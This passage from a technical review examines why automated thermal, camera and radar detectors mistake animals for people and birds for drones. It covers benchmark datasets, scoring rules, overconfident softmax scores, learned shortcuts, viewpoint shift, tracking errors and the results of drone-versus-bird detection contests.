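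The scoring rule may explain part of the failure on small targets. A detection counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the hand-drawn box (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) was at least 0.5. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule is harsh on tiny figures. If a person fills a box of 4 by 12 pixels and the software's box is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the score is only 0.30, although the box still overlaps the person. On HIT-UAV, a public set of thermal drone images, 84% of the detections that failed the rule and had no other target nearby were close enough to a person to pass a distance-based test. A ranger would have found such boxes useful. Bondi and colleagues did not rescore SPOT in this way, so the size of the effect on their results is unknown.

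In the field test, Air Shepherd ran SPOT for 30 minutes at a training site in South Africa. SPOT's recall was 37%, far better than in the laboratory. EyeSpy, operated by an expert, reached 28% recall there, but with only 6% precision. Air Shepherd was pleased enough to plan a wider deployment in Botswana, though a single half-hour exercise is weak evidence of how SPOT would perform over a season of patrols.

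None of these figures measures how often the models confused people with animals, because poachers and animals had separate models and separate test videos. The poacher model's precision counts every box not drawn around a poacher as an error, whether it surrounded a bush, a rock or an antelope. If a poacher video contained no animals, the model could not have mistaken one for a person. A direct test would have run the poacher model on the animal videos and counted the boxes it drew. That count would have mattered on patrol, since a drone over a national park presumably passes far more animals than poachers.

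### BIRDSAI

In *BIRDSAI*, Bondi, Jain and colleagues (2020) released Air Shepherd footage for others to use. The dataset includes 48 real thermal videos, which drones recorded at night from about 60 to 120 metres in South Africa, Malawi and Zimbabwe. These videos have 62,000 labelled frames, with about 120,000 boxes around animals and 34,000 around humans. Another 124 videos come from a simulated African savanna.

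In the footage, the ground was often still too warm just after sunset for bodies to stand out, and the contrast usually became good only by about 10:30 or 11 p.m. Plants at body temperature, heat reflections near trees, motion blur and ghost images from the sensor also caused difficulties.

Here a single network had to find humans and animals and tell them apart. The researchers scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds into a number between 0 and 1. Faster R-CNN scored 0.66 for animals but 0.18 for humans.

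Target size explains part of this gap. The network did about equally badly on small animals and small humans, scoring 0.22 and 0.21, but it scored 0.88 on large animals and only 0.15 on large humans. A lack of examples probably contributed to the low score on large humans, because only one real video showed them and it was in the test set. Weighting the training to compensate for the shortage of humans lowered the human score to 0.16.

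Simulated footage helped more, but only when the training also used unlabelled real images to reduce the difference between simulated and real footage. A network trained this way scored 0.44 across both classes on real video, about the same as the 0.43 from training on labelled real video. A network trained on simulated footage alone scored 0.31.

BIRDSAI made it possible to measure how often detectors mistake animals for people, but average precision does not isolate that error. A detector's score for humans falls whether it mistakes an elephant or a warm bush for a person. The choice of species also limits the dataset's use for farms or battlefields. Most of the animal boxes in the real videos belong to elephants, lions, giraffes and a single dog, while about 20,000 surround animals of unknown species. The label list that Bondi and colleagues publish with the data includes "dog", but one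 dog provides very little training data.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Scores for people have since risen a great deal, at least on standard images. Zhang and Su report an average precision of about 0.94 for people in HIT-UAV, whose 2,898 images show streets, parks and car parks. The median box around a person is 12 by 19 pixels. Barisic Kulas, Jurasovic and Bogdan (2025), in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging*, reached 0.92 on the same collection.

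These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do somewhere new. Venkat and Anjali inferred from the frame numbers that the images seem to come from 39 recording sessions, and that every session has frames in both the training and the test set. The test set can therefore contain scenes almost identical to those used in training. When they put each session entirely in one set or the other, the recall of their own small detector fell from 33% to 12% at the same target rate of false alarms.

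When Venkat and Anjali held out whole sessions, a standard detector, YOLO11n, found 54.5% of people, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. The 54.5% is recall at one threshold, so it cannot be compared directly with the average precision of 0.94. The images contain about four people each, so more than nine in ten detections were correct. Over empty country, with hardly any people to find, the same false-alarm rate would make most detections false.

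Combining several views can reveal people under trees. In one experiment in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation*, six thermal drones followed two people walking through dense forest with a precision of about 92%. The swarm searched for whatever differed most in temperature from its surroundings, so it could presumably have followed a deer too.

Detectors built for animals also do well. Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, flew over Austrian forests at 30 to 60 metres and tested a detector on flights left out of its training. It scored 0.88 on thermal images and 0.81 on colour images. A classifier that used both kinds of image then distinguished red deer, roe deer and wild boar with 96% accuracy. Dionne-Pierre, Foucher and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, report an F1 score (which balances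 precision and recall) of 85% for great blue herons from thermal images alone.

Wildlife surveyors still check doubtful detections by moving closer. In the Korean surveys described in *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, some apparent animals turned out to be waste or other species. When a warm spot appeared during one 2025 flight, the operator interrupted the automatic route and steered the drone by hand to identify it.

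The wildlife results do not show how often a detector would mistake an animal for a person. Markoff and colleagues' detector has only one class, "animal", and HIT-UAV has labels for people and vehicles but none for animals, so a detector can score well on either task without having to distinguish a person from a deer.

Barisic Kulas and colleagues trained one network on people, cars and deer together. It scored 0.93 for deer and 0.66 for people. However, the people were real and often tiny, while the deer were computer models pasted into real thermal backgrounds, one in each test image. The network may have learned to spot the pasting as much as the animal. Real aerial thermal footage of both people and animals is scarce. Of the five public collections of aerial thermal images they compare, only BIRDSAI includes both.

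## Why trained classifiers make confident mistakes about animals

The shortage of footage showing both people and animals explains only some of the errors. A classifier can also label a dog as a person because its label list has no better option, because it learned a misleading clue, or because the camera now looks down from a drone instead of across a field. The confidence score can then be far too high, and a tracker can keep the wrong label after the view has improved. Several of these faults can occur at once, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single false alarm which of them caused it.

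### No label for a dog

A classification network computes a raw score for each label on its list. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the only labels are "person" and "vehicle", with raw scores a and b, the final score for "person" is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a classifier gives a dog raw scores of 2 for "person" and −1 for "vehicle", the final score for "person" is e² / (e² + e⁻¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or 95%. The table shows two variations.

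| Labels | Raw scores for the dog | Final score for "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Person, vehicle | 2, −1 | 95% |
| Person, vehicle | −4, −7 | 95% |
| Person, vehicle, animal | 2, −1, 4 | 12% |

The first two results are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. A dog that matches both labels badly can get the same 95% as a dog that looks a lot like a person. In either case, the figure means only that the dog resembles a person more than a vehicle. In the third row, a competing label takes 88% of the total probability.

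Most detectors can reject every label on their list, because they also have a "background" class or score each label separately. A common formula for separate scoring is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which gives the dog in the second row a "person" score of only 2%, too low for an alert, but still gives the dog in the first row 88%. Separate scoring therefore helps with animals that resemble nothing on the list, but much less with those that resemble a person.

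Detectors ignore many unfamiliar objects. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) note in *Beyond Known Objects* that most deployed detectors still work from a fixed list of classes. They tested a detector with 80 classes on pictures containing 1,853 labelled objects from outside its list. Its confidence scores for these objects largely overlapped with its scores for empty background, so a normal threshold would discard many of these objects. Missing them is dangerous when a self-driving car is approaching fallen cargo, but it reduces false alarms for a guard.

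A detector can give an unfamiliar object the wrong label with high confidence. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) show a detector with a "horse" class but no "giraffe" class labelling a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. They also measured how well confidence separates familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, using a public detector trained on 20 everyday classes. A confidence threshold that kept 95% of its detections in ordinary test pictures also kept 72 to 75% of its detections in pictures that were supposed to contain none of those classes.

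That figure is probably somewhat too high. Lee and colleagues used the standard benchmark, and Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that some of its supposedly unfamiliar pictures contain people, one of the 20 classes. The benchmark counts correct detections of these people as errors.

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text that includes the names of most animals. But an operator who uses one as a detector usually gives it a fixed list of labels, and it compares each object only with those. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six such classifiers and seven such detectors. They ran every picture twice, once with the full list of labels and once without the labels of the objects in the picture, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. When they set the threshold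 for accepting answers to keep 95% of the correct ones from the first run, only 46 to 58% of the classifiers' accepted answers across both runs were correct. The best detector reached 22%. These percentages depend on the test's even mix of complete and incomplete lists, but the errors show that broad training does not make up for a missing label. Adding ever more labels to the classifiers' lists lowered their accuracy and made unfamiliar objects harder to reject.

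Newer models still have trouble when every specific option is wrong. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs. The last option was always "None of the above". When that was the right answer, even the strongest models chose it only about half the time, and people did considerably better. A version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters chose it in 35% of these cases, only slightly more often than an older version with 7 billion (32%). When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the 20 open models in the test still picked a specific answer to nearly half of the questions.

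Detectors that take written labels can be sensitive to small details of the label list. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that YOLO World, one such detector, produced substantially more false positives on crops without an empty label to compete with the real ones.

### Few or no animals in the training data

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all the examples, so an animal that rarely appears in them has little influence on the result. If one training example in a thousand is a dog, a network that labels every dog "person" can still be right on 99.9% of the examples.

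Developers train a detector to find the listed classes and ignore everything else, so even an unlabelled dog in the background of a training picture can serve as an example of something to ignore. If the dog looks rather like a person, it is a hard negative, an example that resembles a target but isn't one. If the training data contain no dogs, the detector's response to one depends on which features it happened to learn for telling people from trees, cars and bare ground.

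Classifiers are most likely to mislabel animals that resemble a class they were trained on. Montoya and colleagues tested three widely used detector designs trained on classes that included dog, cat, horse and cow. The detectors most often mislabeled unfamiliar objects similar to these classes, including foxes, bears, leopards and zebras. They usually did not label objects that looked very different.

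In a clear close-up photograph, a dog looks little like a person, so a detector without a dog class will probably ignore it or label it as another animal. In a thermal image from a high-flying drone, the two look similar because each covers only a few pixels. Training on ordinary dog photographs would do little to help the detector tell them apart. Developers need images of dogs taken with the same kind of sensor and from the same height as their images of people, and the footage described in the previous section contains very few.

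Military developers may also lack varied training images, as the news site Defense One explains in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). They may have many overhead pictures, for example, but very few of any other type because nobody needed them at the time. Pictures of foreign missiles from many angles are also harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Better training might have prevented the error, but the algorithm could also have lacked a suitable label for either one.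 The article doesn't give its labels or training data.

### Shortcuts

A network can get the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, if every training picture of an intruder shows a fence and no other picture does, the fence predicts the label "person" as well as the person does. Training doesn't penalise the network for relying on the fence, so it may later label a dog beside a fence as a person.

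The best-known demonstration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' decisions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an existing image network. They chose the 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

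The researchers made this classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight decisions were right, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the decision, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment shows that informed people can miss a shortcut when they look only at the results. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment doesn't measure how often shortcuts arise by accident.

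The same paper describes a shortcut that the researchers did not plant. A text classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test messages from the same collection as its training messages, but with 57% accuracy on websites about the two subjects. The collection contained clues such as authors' names and header lines, which were useless elsewhere. When the researchers removed many of these clues, accuracy fell to 89% on the original collection but rose to 69% on the websites, so anyone comparing the two versions by their ordinary test scores would have chosen the one that did worse on the websites.

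A network can also learn only a crude version of the object it is meant to detect. In October 2024, Kim, a camera-trap developer who had processed millions of images, reported on the conservation forum WILDLABS that streaks from spider webs and rain made a detector report people who weren't there, sometimes with very high confidence. According to Kim, the detector had learned to treat a person as a roughly vertical shape with a lump on top and angled bits at the sides, so a slanting streak counted as an arm. Better models made these errors less often, but the detector in this example was already large, with about 59 million parameters. Many models that run on the camera itself have about one million, so they have less capacity to learn finer distinctions.

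Kim inferred this from false positives and did not test it, but it fits the pictures and suggests a specific risk with animals, because a dog sitting upright and facing the camera is also a vertical shape with a lump on top. In reply, Lars Holst Hansen of Aarhus University pointed to *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), which found that two older networks used texture and short pieces of edge but not an object's overall shape. Such a network might respond to the streak's slanting edge alone, while a person would see at once that the streak isn't attached to a shoulder.

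Large vision-language models also make this kind of systematic error. *DASH* (2025) describes an automated search for pictures in which a model reports an object that is absent. The search found more than 19,000 clusters of similar pictures, and the errors also appeared in seven other models. If two models share a false association, using one to check the other adds little protection.

### New viewpoints, weather and seasons

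Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. With animals, a change of viewpoint may be enough to cause it. A dog seen from the side has a horizontal body and four legs, which clearly distinguish it from a standing person, but from directly above the legs are hidden and the dog and the person both appear as small warm patches. The season also matters, because a thick winter coat holds in body heat and makes an animal look cooler to a thermal camera.

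The US Air Force ran into this problem with an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test publicly in 2021, according to Defense One. The developers first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy on the new data was "maybe about 25 percent".

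The 90% in the article's headline was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. The program had performed well in perfect conditions, but Simpson gave no accuracy figure for those conditions, and he didn't report the number of pictures or the types of error. Simpson blamed the training data, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two sets of data, so we can't tell from the test which change made the program perform worse. The test involved no animals, but a classifier trained on pictures of dogs and people taken from a tower would face the same change of angle if someone mounted it on a drone.

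Bad weather and poor visibility also reduce accuracy. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence system, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In adverse conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current software. They also don't separate missed targets from harmless things labelled as targets.

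*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a detector trained on one collection of road scenes and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. If that pattern holds for guard systems, unfamiliar conditions would more often cause them to miss a person than to mistake a dog for one. But new terrain can also contain new things that resemble people, like the sun-warmed rocks in Tanzania or the bushes in the search for the missing woman. The balance between misses and false alarms probably depends on the place as much as on the detector.

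Some kinds of image degradation reduce accuracy far more than others. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and degraded the pictures in six ways. The better model's accuracy stayed at 87% or above under blur, compression, glare, tilting and loss of detail. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The other model's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%.

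### Confidence scores that are too high

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new kinds of data, reports that calibration, the match between confidence scores and actual accuracy, often breaks down on such data. The mismatch can also vary with the object's class, its size and its position in the picture. Scores that are reliable for people who appear large and close may therefore be far too high for people who appear small and distant.

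Training is part of the reason. A common method minimises a penalty of −ln p, where p is the score of the correct label. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.051 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing scores upwards even when the labels are already right. One way to raise p is to scale up all the raw scores. Doubling those in the first row of the softmax table, from 2 and −1 to 4 and −2, leaves the dog labelled "person" but raises that label's score from 95% to 99.8%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes an image network whose scores were too close to 0 and 1, and notes that softmax scores obey the rules of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

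A well-calibrated classifier can become overconfident when the base rate changes, even if people and animals look just as they did in the calibration data. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of people and animals, so that detections with a "person" score of 0.9 include nine people for every animal. At a remote fence where 99 animals pass for every person, a detection with the same score has odds of 9 to 99 of being a person, or about 8%, but the display would still show 90%.

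Some pictures are ambiguous, and no calculation can recover a difference that the picture doesn't contain. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) finds that an uncertainty measure that works well on clearly different inputs can fail when an unknown input closely resembles a known class. But a classifier can learn to give an ambiguous shape a middling score if its training data include enough correctly labeled dogs that look like crouching people. If the data include only the people, it will probably learn that the shape means "person" and give the dog a high score for "person" too.

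A model that can report its uncertainty in words isn't necessarily better calibrated. Ferdous prompted the better of the two small models to output its confidence as a number. The average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions, including severe darkness, where 78% of the answers were wrong. On clean pictures the confidence seemed well calibrated, but only because nearly every answer was right.

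The probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers were much more useful. In most conditions, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one more than 90% of the time. In severe darkness this fell to about 60%, barely better than chance, so the signal failed when an operator would have needed it most. The models were small, with about two billion parameters, and were answering questions about food. Larger models may do better.

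Training a model to report its confidence more accurately may not fix the problem either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines an eight-billion-parameter model that writes out its observations and reasoning before it scores them. When the researchers varied parts of this text, the model's confidence in its visual observations stayed almost the same in about 64 to 73% of cases. After calibration training, the share was 70 to 79%. An operator who reads a careful description of a dog-like shape therefore can't assume that the confidence score beneath it reflects that description.

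Recalibration can make a detector's confidence scores more accurate without improving its ability to detect objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration brought the scores closer to the detector's actual performance, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

### One wrong label over many frames

A tracker has to combine the labels from successive frames, which often disagree. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) reports that detectors designed to flag unknown objects frequently assign contradictory labels to overlapping boxes around the same object. Shifting the edge of a box slightly can change the label from "known" to "unknown". The box around a running dog shifts in every frame, so the dog may switch between being labeled "person" and having no label.

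How long a wrong label lasts depends on how the tracker combines labels from different frames. If it takes a majority vote, a few misclassified frames don't change the result. If it keeps the label from the moment it confirmed the track, or the label with the highest score so far, a brief error can last as long as the dog stays in view. A dog that faces the camera for half a second appears in 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and the TriNetra system needs only three to confirm a track.

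Combining scores from successive frames can also make a weak error look certain. Suppose a classifier gives a dog a "person" score of 0.6 in each frame, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the tracker starts from even odds and treats the frames as independent evidence, the odds after ten frames are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a score of 98%. This would be correct for ten independent observations, such as views from widely different angles, but ten successive frames contain little more evidence than one.

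Published examples of this fault with animals are lacking, and the closest documented case involves an aircraft. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that its computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Brookings, the inquiry found several failures that left the error uncorrected. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft did not work, either because the jet's transponder failed or because the battery could not receive its signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They fired in self-defence, without the wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected the label.

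## Birds mistaken for drones

Birds are the main animal that drone-detection systems at airports, military bases and power stations mistake for a target. A bird and a small drone are about the same size, fly at similar heights and speeds, and reflect radar about equally well. When either is still far enough away for a warning to be useful, it may cover only a few pixels of a camera image. *Drone recognition using deep learning methods* (2026) compared classifiers that labelled each image "Bird" or "Drone", and their main error was labelling birds as drones.

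### Similar size, speed and echo

Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, measured three drones and four trained birds of prey with two radars. The drones weighed 1.2 to 3.3 kilograms and were 35 to 90 centimetres wide. The birds, from a northern hawk owl to a tawny eagle, weighed 0.3 to 1.8 kilograms and had wingspans of 45 to 175 centimetres. The researchers set up the radars for drones and birds moving at up to about 10 metres per second.

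The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's radar cross-section. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (Svanström, Alonso-Fernandez and Englund, 2022) gives a cross-section of 0.02 square metres for a common hobby drone and similar values for flying birds. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives about 100 square metres for a jet. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, detection range grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section. A radar that can just detect the jet at 100 kilometres would therefore detect the drone at about 12 kilometres, and it would also pick up many birds at that distance.

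### Rotors and wingbeats

Radar can tell drones from birds by their micro-Doppler signatures, the extra frequency shifts that spinning rotors and beating wings add to the radar echo. A small drone's rotors typically turn about 100 times a second, while the birds in Rahman and Robertson's test beat their wings at most about ten times a second.

Rotor blades also move much faster than the drone itself. The tip of a 13-centimetre blade turning 100 times a second travels at 2π × 0.13 × 100, or about 82 metres per second. That speed shifts a 94-gigahertz radar signal by up to about 50 kilohertz, while a body moving at 10 metres per second shifts it by about 6 kilohertz.

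A radar has to repeat its signal every 10 microseconds to measure a 50-kilohertz shift without ambiguity, and this is demanding for the hardware. Rahman and Robertson mostly repeated theirs every 80 microseconds. At that rate they could not make out individual blades, but the rotors still produced a broad smear on both sides of the signal from the drone's body, which birds do not produce.

All the drones and birds flew straight towards or away from the radars, within about 170 metres of them, and the birds were flying between perches. The test shows that the signatures differ clearly in good conditions. The difference is harder to detect at longer range, mainly because small plastic blades reflect so little. Svanström and colleagues put the rotor echo at 20 to 25 decibels below the body's, or roughly 100 to 300 times weaker. By the fourth-power rule, a radar would lose the rotors at a quarter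 to a third of the distance at which it loses the body. If it can detect a drone at 5 kilometres, it might recognise the rotors only within 1.2 to 1.6 kilometres. Further out, the drone appears as a small moving echo with no visible rotors, and a gliding bird presumably looks the same.

The Doppler shift from a drone's rotors also depends on the viewing angle. Rotors spin in a roughly horizontal plane, so the shift shrinks with the cosine of the drone's elevation angle above the radar. At 60 degrees it is half as large as at the horizon.

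The time a radar dwells on a target also matters, and Gong and colleagues conclude that it should be neither too short nor too long. They found hardly any rotor signal with a radar that dwelt on a drone for 2.7 milliseconds, in which a rotor turning 100 times a second completes about a quarter of a turn. Another radar, with a dwell of 89 milliseconds, picked up a rotor signal about a tenth as strong as the body's. Even the longer dwell would not cover a complete wingbeat, which takes a tenth of a second or more. But with longer dwells, the radar updates each track less often, which makes a manoeuvring drone harder to follow.

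Choosing a wavelength involves a similar compromise. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, a long-wavelength (L-band) radar received a stronger echo from the drone as a whole, but a shorter-wavelength (X-band) radar detected the rotors much better.

Radar software can also classify an object by its speed and flight path, but this takes longer and needs a steady track, which is hard to get from a weak echo. Some birds follow paths much like a drone's.

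### Shape and movement on camera

If a camera 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 degrees of sky, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres at a distance of 500 metres. The smallest drone in Rahman and Robertson's test would then be about one pixel wide, and their Harris hawk, with its wings spread, about four. A lens that covers only 10 degrees would make the drone about eight pixels wide and the hawk about 25, enough to give some idea of shape. But the camera would cover only a sixth of the width of sky, so something else would have to aim it. Svanström and colleagues used a fish-eye camera to detect moving objects and steer the narrower cameras towards them.

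When an object is too small to have a clear shape, its movement from frame to frame may still identify it. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) reports that the leading method of 2021 found drones in single frames and then used tracking to reduce false alarms, but still failed to tell distant birds from drones in most scenarios. The paper proposes classifying a sequence of images of the same object together. A sequence can show a wingbeat or a change of course, which a single frame cannot.

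Cameras do worst when the drone is far away, the camera is moving, the light is poor or the background is cluttered. In *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025) describe a video of a drone crossing a hillside where distant rocks and plants looked so much like drones that the researchers themselves sometimes confused them. They also report that in an earlier test of the Swedish system, the cameras' false alarms came mainly from insects and clouds rather than birds.

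### The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge

SafeShore, a border-protection project funded by the European Union, started a public drone-detection contest in 2017. Software had to raise an alarm and mark the position when a drone appeared in a video, but not when a bird did. Coluccia, Ghenescu and colleagues describe the first edition in *Drone-vs-bird detection challenge at IEEE AVSS2017*. It supplied five training videos and one test video of 660 frames, in which a bird approached the drone until their paths crossed in the picture.

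The organisers scored each frame by drawing the smallest box that enclosed both the true box around the drone and the software's box, then dividing its area by the area of the true box. If the true box covered 24 pixels and the enclosing box 45, the penalty was 45 / 24, or 1.875. A perfect match scored 1, and extra boxes added further penalties. The final score was the root mean square over all frames, which gives large errors extra weight. The winning team, from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, scored 1.0, while the worst entry scored 177. The winning software first picked out regions that might contain a drone, then used a second network to separate drones from distractors such as birds.

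One video with one bird is a very small test, and later editions were harder. By 2020 there were 77 training videos and 14 test videos. The training videos included eight types of drone, and most of the drones in them covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. The organisers now ranked entries by average precision and counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2021) reports that 23 teams requested the data but only three submitted valid results. Those three teams' best scores were 80.0%, 79.8% and 66.8%.

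The winning entry scored 80% average precision despite many false detections. It found 87% of the 14,626 labelled drone appearances but submitted 57,430 boxes, so nearly four in five of its boxes were wrong. Many of the wrong boxes had very low confidence scores and hardly affected the average precision, and an operator could remove them by raising the confidence threshold.

Despite the contest's name, its organisers did not label the birds. A box around a bird counted as the same kind of error as a box around a cloud, so the scores do not show how many errors involved birds. Coluccia and colleagues reported only that all three methods generally produced more false alarms in videos with several birds, including one video of a whole flock.

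The runner-up also found that its detector performed worse on unfamiliar scenes. Average precision was 94% on test frames from videos used in training, but averaged 66% on new videos and varied widely among them.

*The Drone-vs-Bird Detection Grand Challenge at ICASSP 2023* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2024) reviews that year's contest, whose videos included footage from moving cameras and birds flying in the foreground. Laroca and colleagues describe the leading entries. The winner's software tracked each object and used eight images from the track to decide whether it was a drone. The runner-up estimated the number of drones in each video and kept only that many of the highest-confidence detections in each frame. Laroca and colleagues rejected this method for their own system because it suits short contest videos but not a continuous live feed.

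Their system finished in the top three in 2025. It examined each frame both whole and in four overlapping parts, which were enlarged to make distant drones bigger. The contest videos still had no bird labels, so they added other collections that did. They found that training with both "drone" and "bird" labels worked slightly better than training with "drone" alone. On seven videos kept out of training, average precision was 74%, up from 55% without the enlarged parts. It ranged from 45% on the hardest video to 99% on the easiest.

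| Edition | Test material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One video | Penalty (1 is perfect) | 1.0, winner |
| 2020 | 14 videos | Average precision | 80.0%, winner |
| 2025 | Seven videos chosen by the team | Average precision | 73.9%, a top-three team |

These results do not show whether detectors improved, because the videos and the scoring changed. Methods shifted from judging single frames to judging tracks, but training on the contest videos alone may not prepare a detector for other places. A recent detector trained on them reached an average precision of only 48% on a different collection of drone images (*LRDDv3*, 2026).

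### Thermal cameras in 2026

Thermal cameras can search for drones at night. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested standard detectors on three public collections of thermal images. Its most detailed results come from CST Anti-UAV, which contains 220 sequences recorded in cities and the countryside. The paper reports the miss rate, which is the share of drones the detectors missed (1 minus recall), and the false-discovery rate, which is the share of detections that were wrong (1 minus precision).

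The reference detector, YOLOv8l, missed 54% of the drones in the CST test videos, and 3% of its detections were wrong. Both figures varied with the background.

| Background | Miss rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1.3% |
| Sky | 22% | 3.3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2.0% |
| Jungle | 58% | 0.9% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11.1% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2.4% |

The miss rate also varied with size. The detector missed 71% of drones whose boxes covered fewer than 64 pixels, 45% of those between 64 and 255 pixels, and 34% of those between 256 and 1,023. It missed 69% of larger drones, probably because the collection contains so few of them. Lenhard and colleagues give false-discovery rates by background but not by size. The miss rate rose from 38% to 65% when the drone was about as warm as its surroundings.

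The false-discovery rate of 3% is low partly because the collection has about one drone per frame. If the test videos have the same ratio, the detector made about one false detection every 70 frames, or one every three seconds at 25 frames a second. Many of these probably came from the same object in successive frames. Still, at an airport where days may pass without a drone, nearly all detections would be false at that rate.

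The benchmark gives no error rate for birds. One of the three collections, LRDDv3, labels birds as a separate class, but Lenhard and colleagues treated them as background and trained every detector to find only drones. CST also contains birds, among other distractors. The false detections Lenhard and colleagues describe involved aircraft and the letters and numbers that some cameras print on the picture.

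The detector could perform much worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on. After training on CST, it missed 99.9% of the drones in LRDDv3, and 98% of its few detections were wrong. LRDDv3 shows temperature in false colours, while CST uses shades of grey. This may explain part of the failure, but the scenes and camera positions also differ.

### The clam-dropping bird

People also mistake birds for drones. *So you think you saw a drone?*, a blog post by someone who has investigated drone sightings for years, recounts an alert in the Washington area about a drone reportedly dropping unknown "payloads" on the roof of an installation. The response team set up cameras and radio scanners and found a bird dropping clams on the roof to break their shells.

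A person, not software, mistook the bird for a drone, and the mistake led to a ground search rather than a fighter scramble or an interceptor launch. The account is personal and undated, but it illustrates how context can mislead an observer. Dropping objects on a guarded building would be alarming if a drone did it, but it is normal for a bird that eats shellfish. The cameras helped because they let the team watch the object for longer.

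### Filtering out birds and losing drones

The simplest way to avoid false alarms from birds is to ignore anything small, slow or low. Gong and colleagues explain that traditional air-defence radars do this. Operators can point the beam higher, or raise the minimum speed or echo strength for detection. These settings work well when the threat is a jet or a missile, but they also filter out small drones. If birds and drones both fly at up to about 10 metres per second, no minimum speed can filter out all the birds and keep the drones.

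Dedicated drone radars keep the weak, slow echoes and try to classify them afterwards, which moves the compromise to the classifier. In the 2020 contest, the runner-up tried training on extra pictures that contained no drones. This reduced false detections, but it also removed so many correct ones that the overall result was worse. Laroca and colleagues had the same problem in 2025 when they added a second classifier to check each detection. Every network they tried filtered out many false alarms but also discarded many real drones.

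In the thermal benchmark, the detector that missed fewer drones also produced far more false detections. Against a jungle background, the smaller detector, YOLOv8s, missed 31% of drones, while the larger YOLOv8l missed 58%. However, 59% of YOLOv8s's detections were false, compared with 0.9% of YOLOv8l's. At the same confidence threshold, a guard using YOLOv8s would find more of the drones, but more than half of the guard's checks would turn up something other than a drone.

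## Border towers and armed drones since 2018

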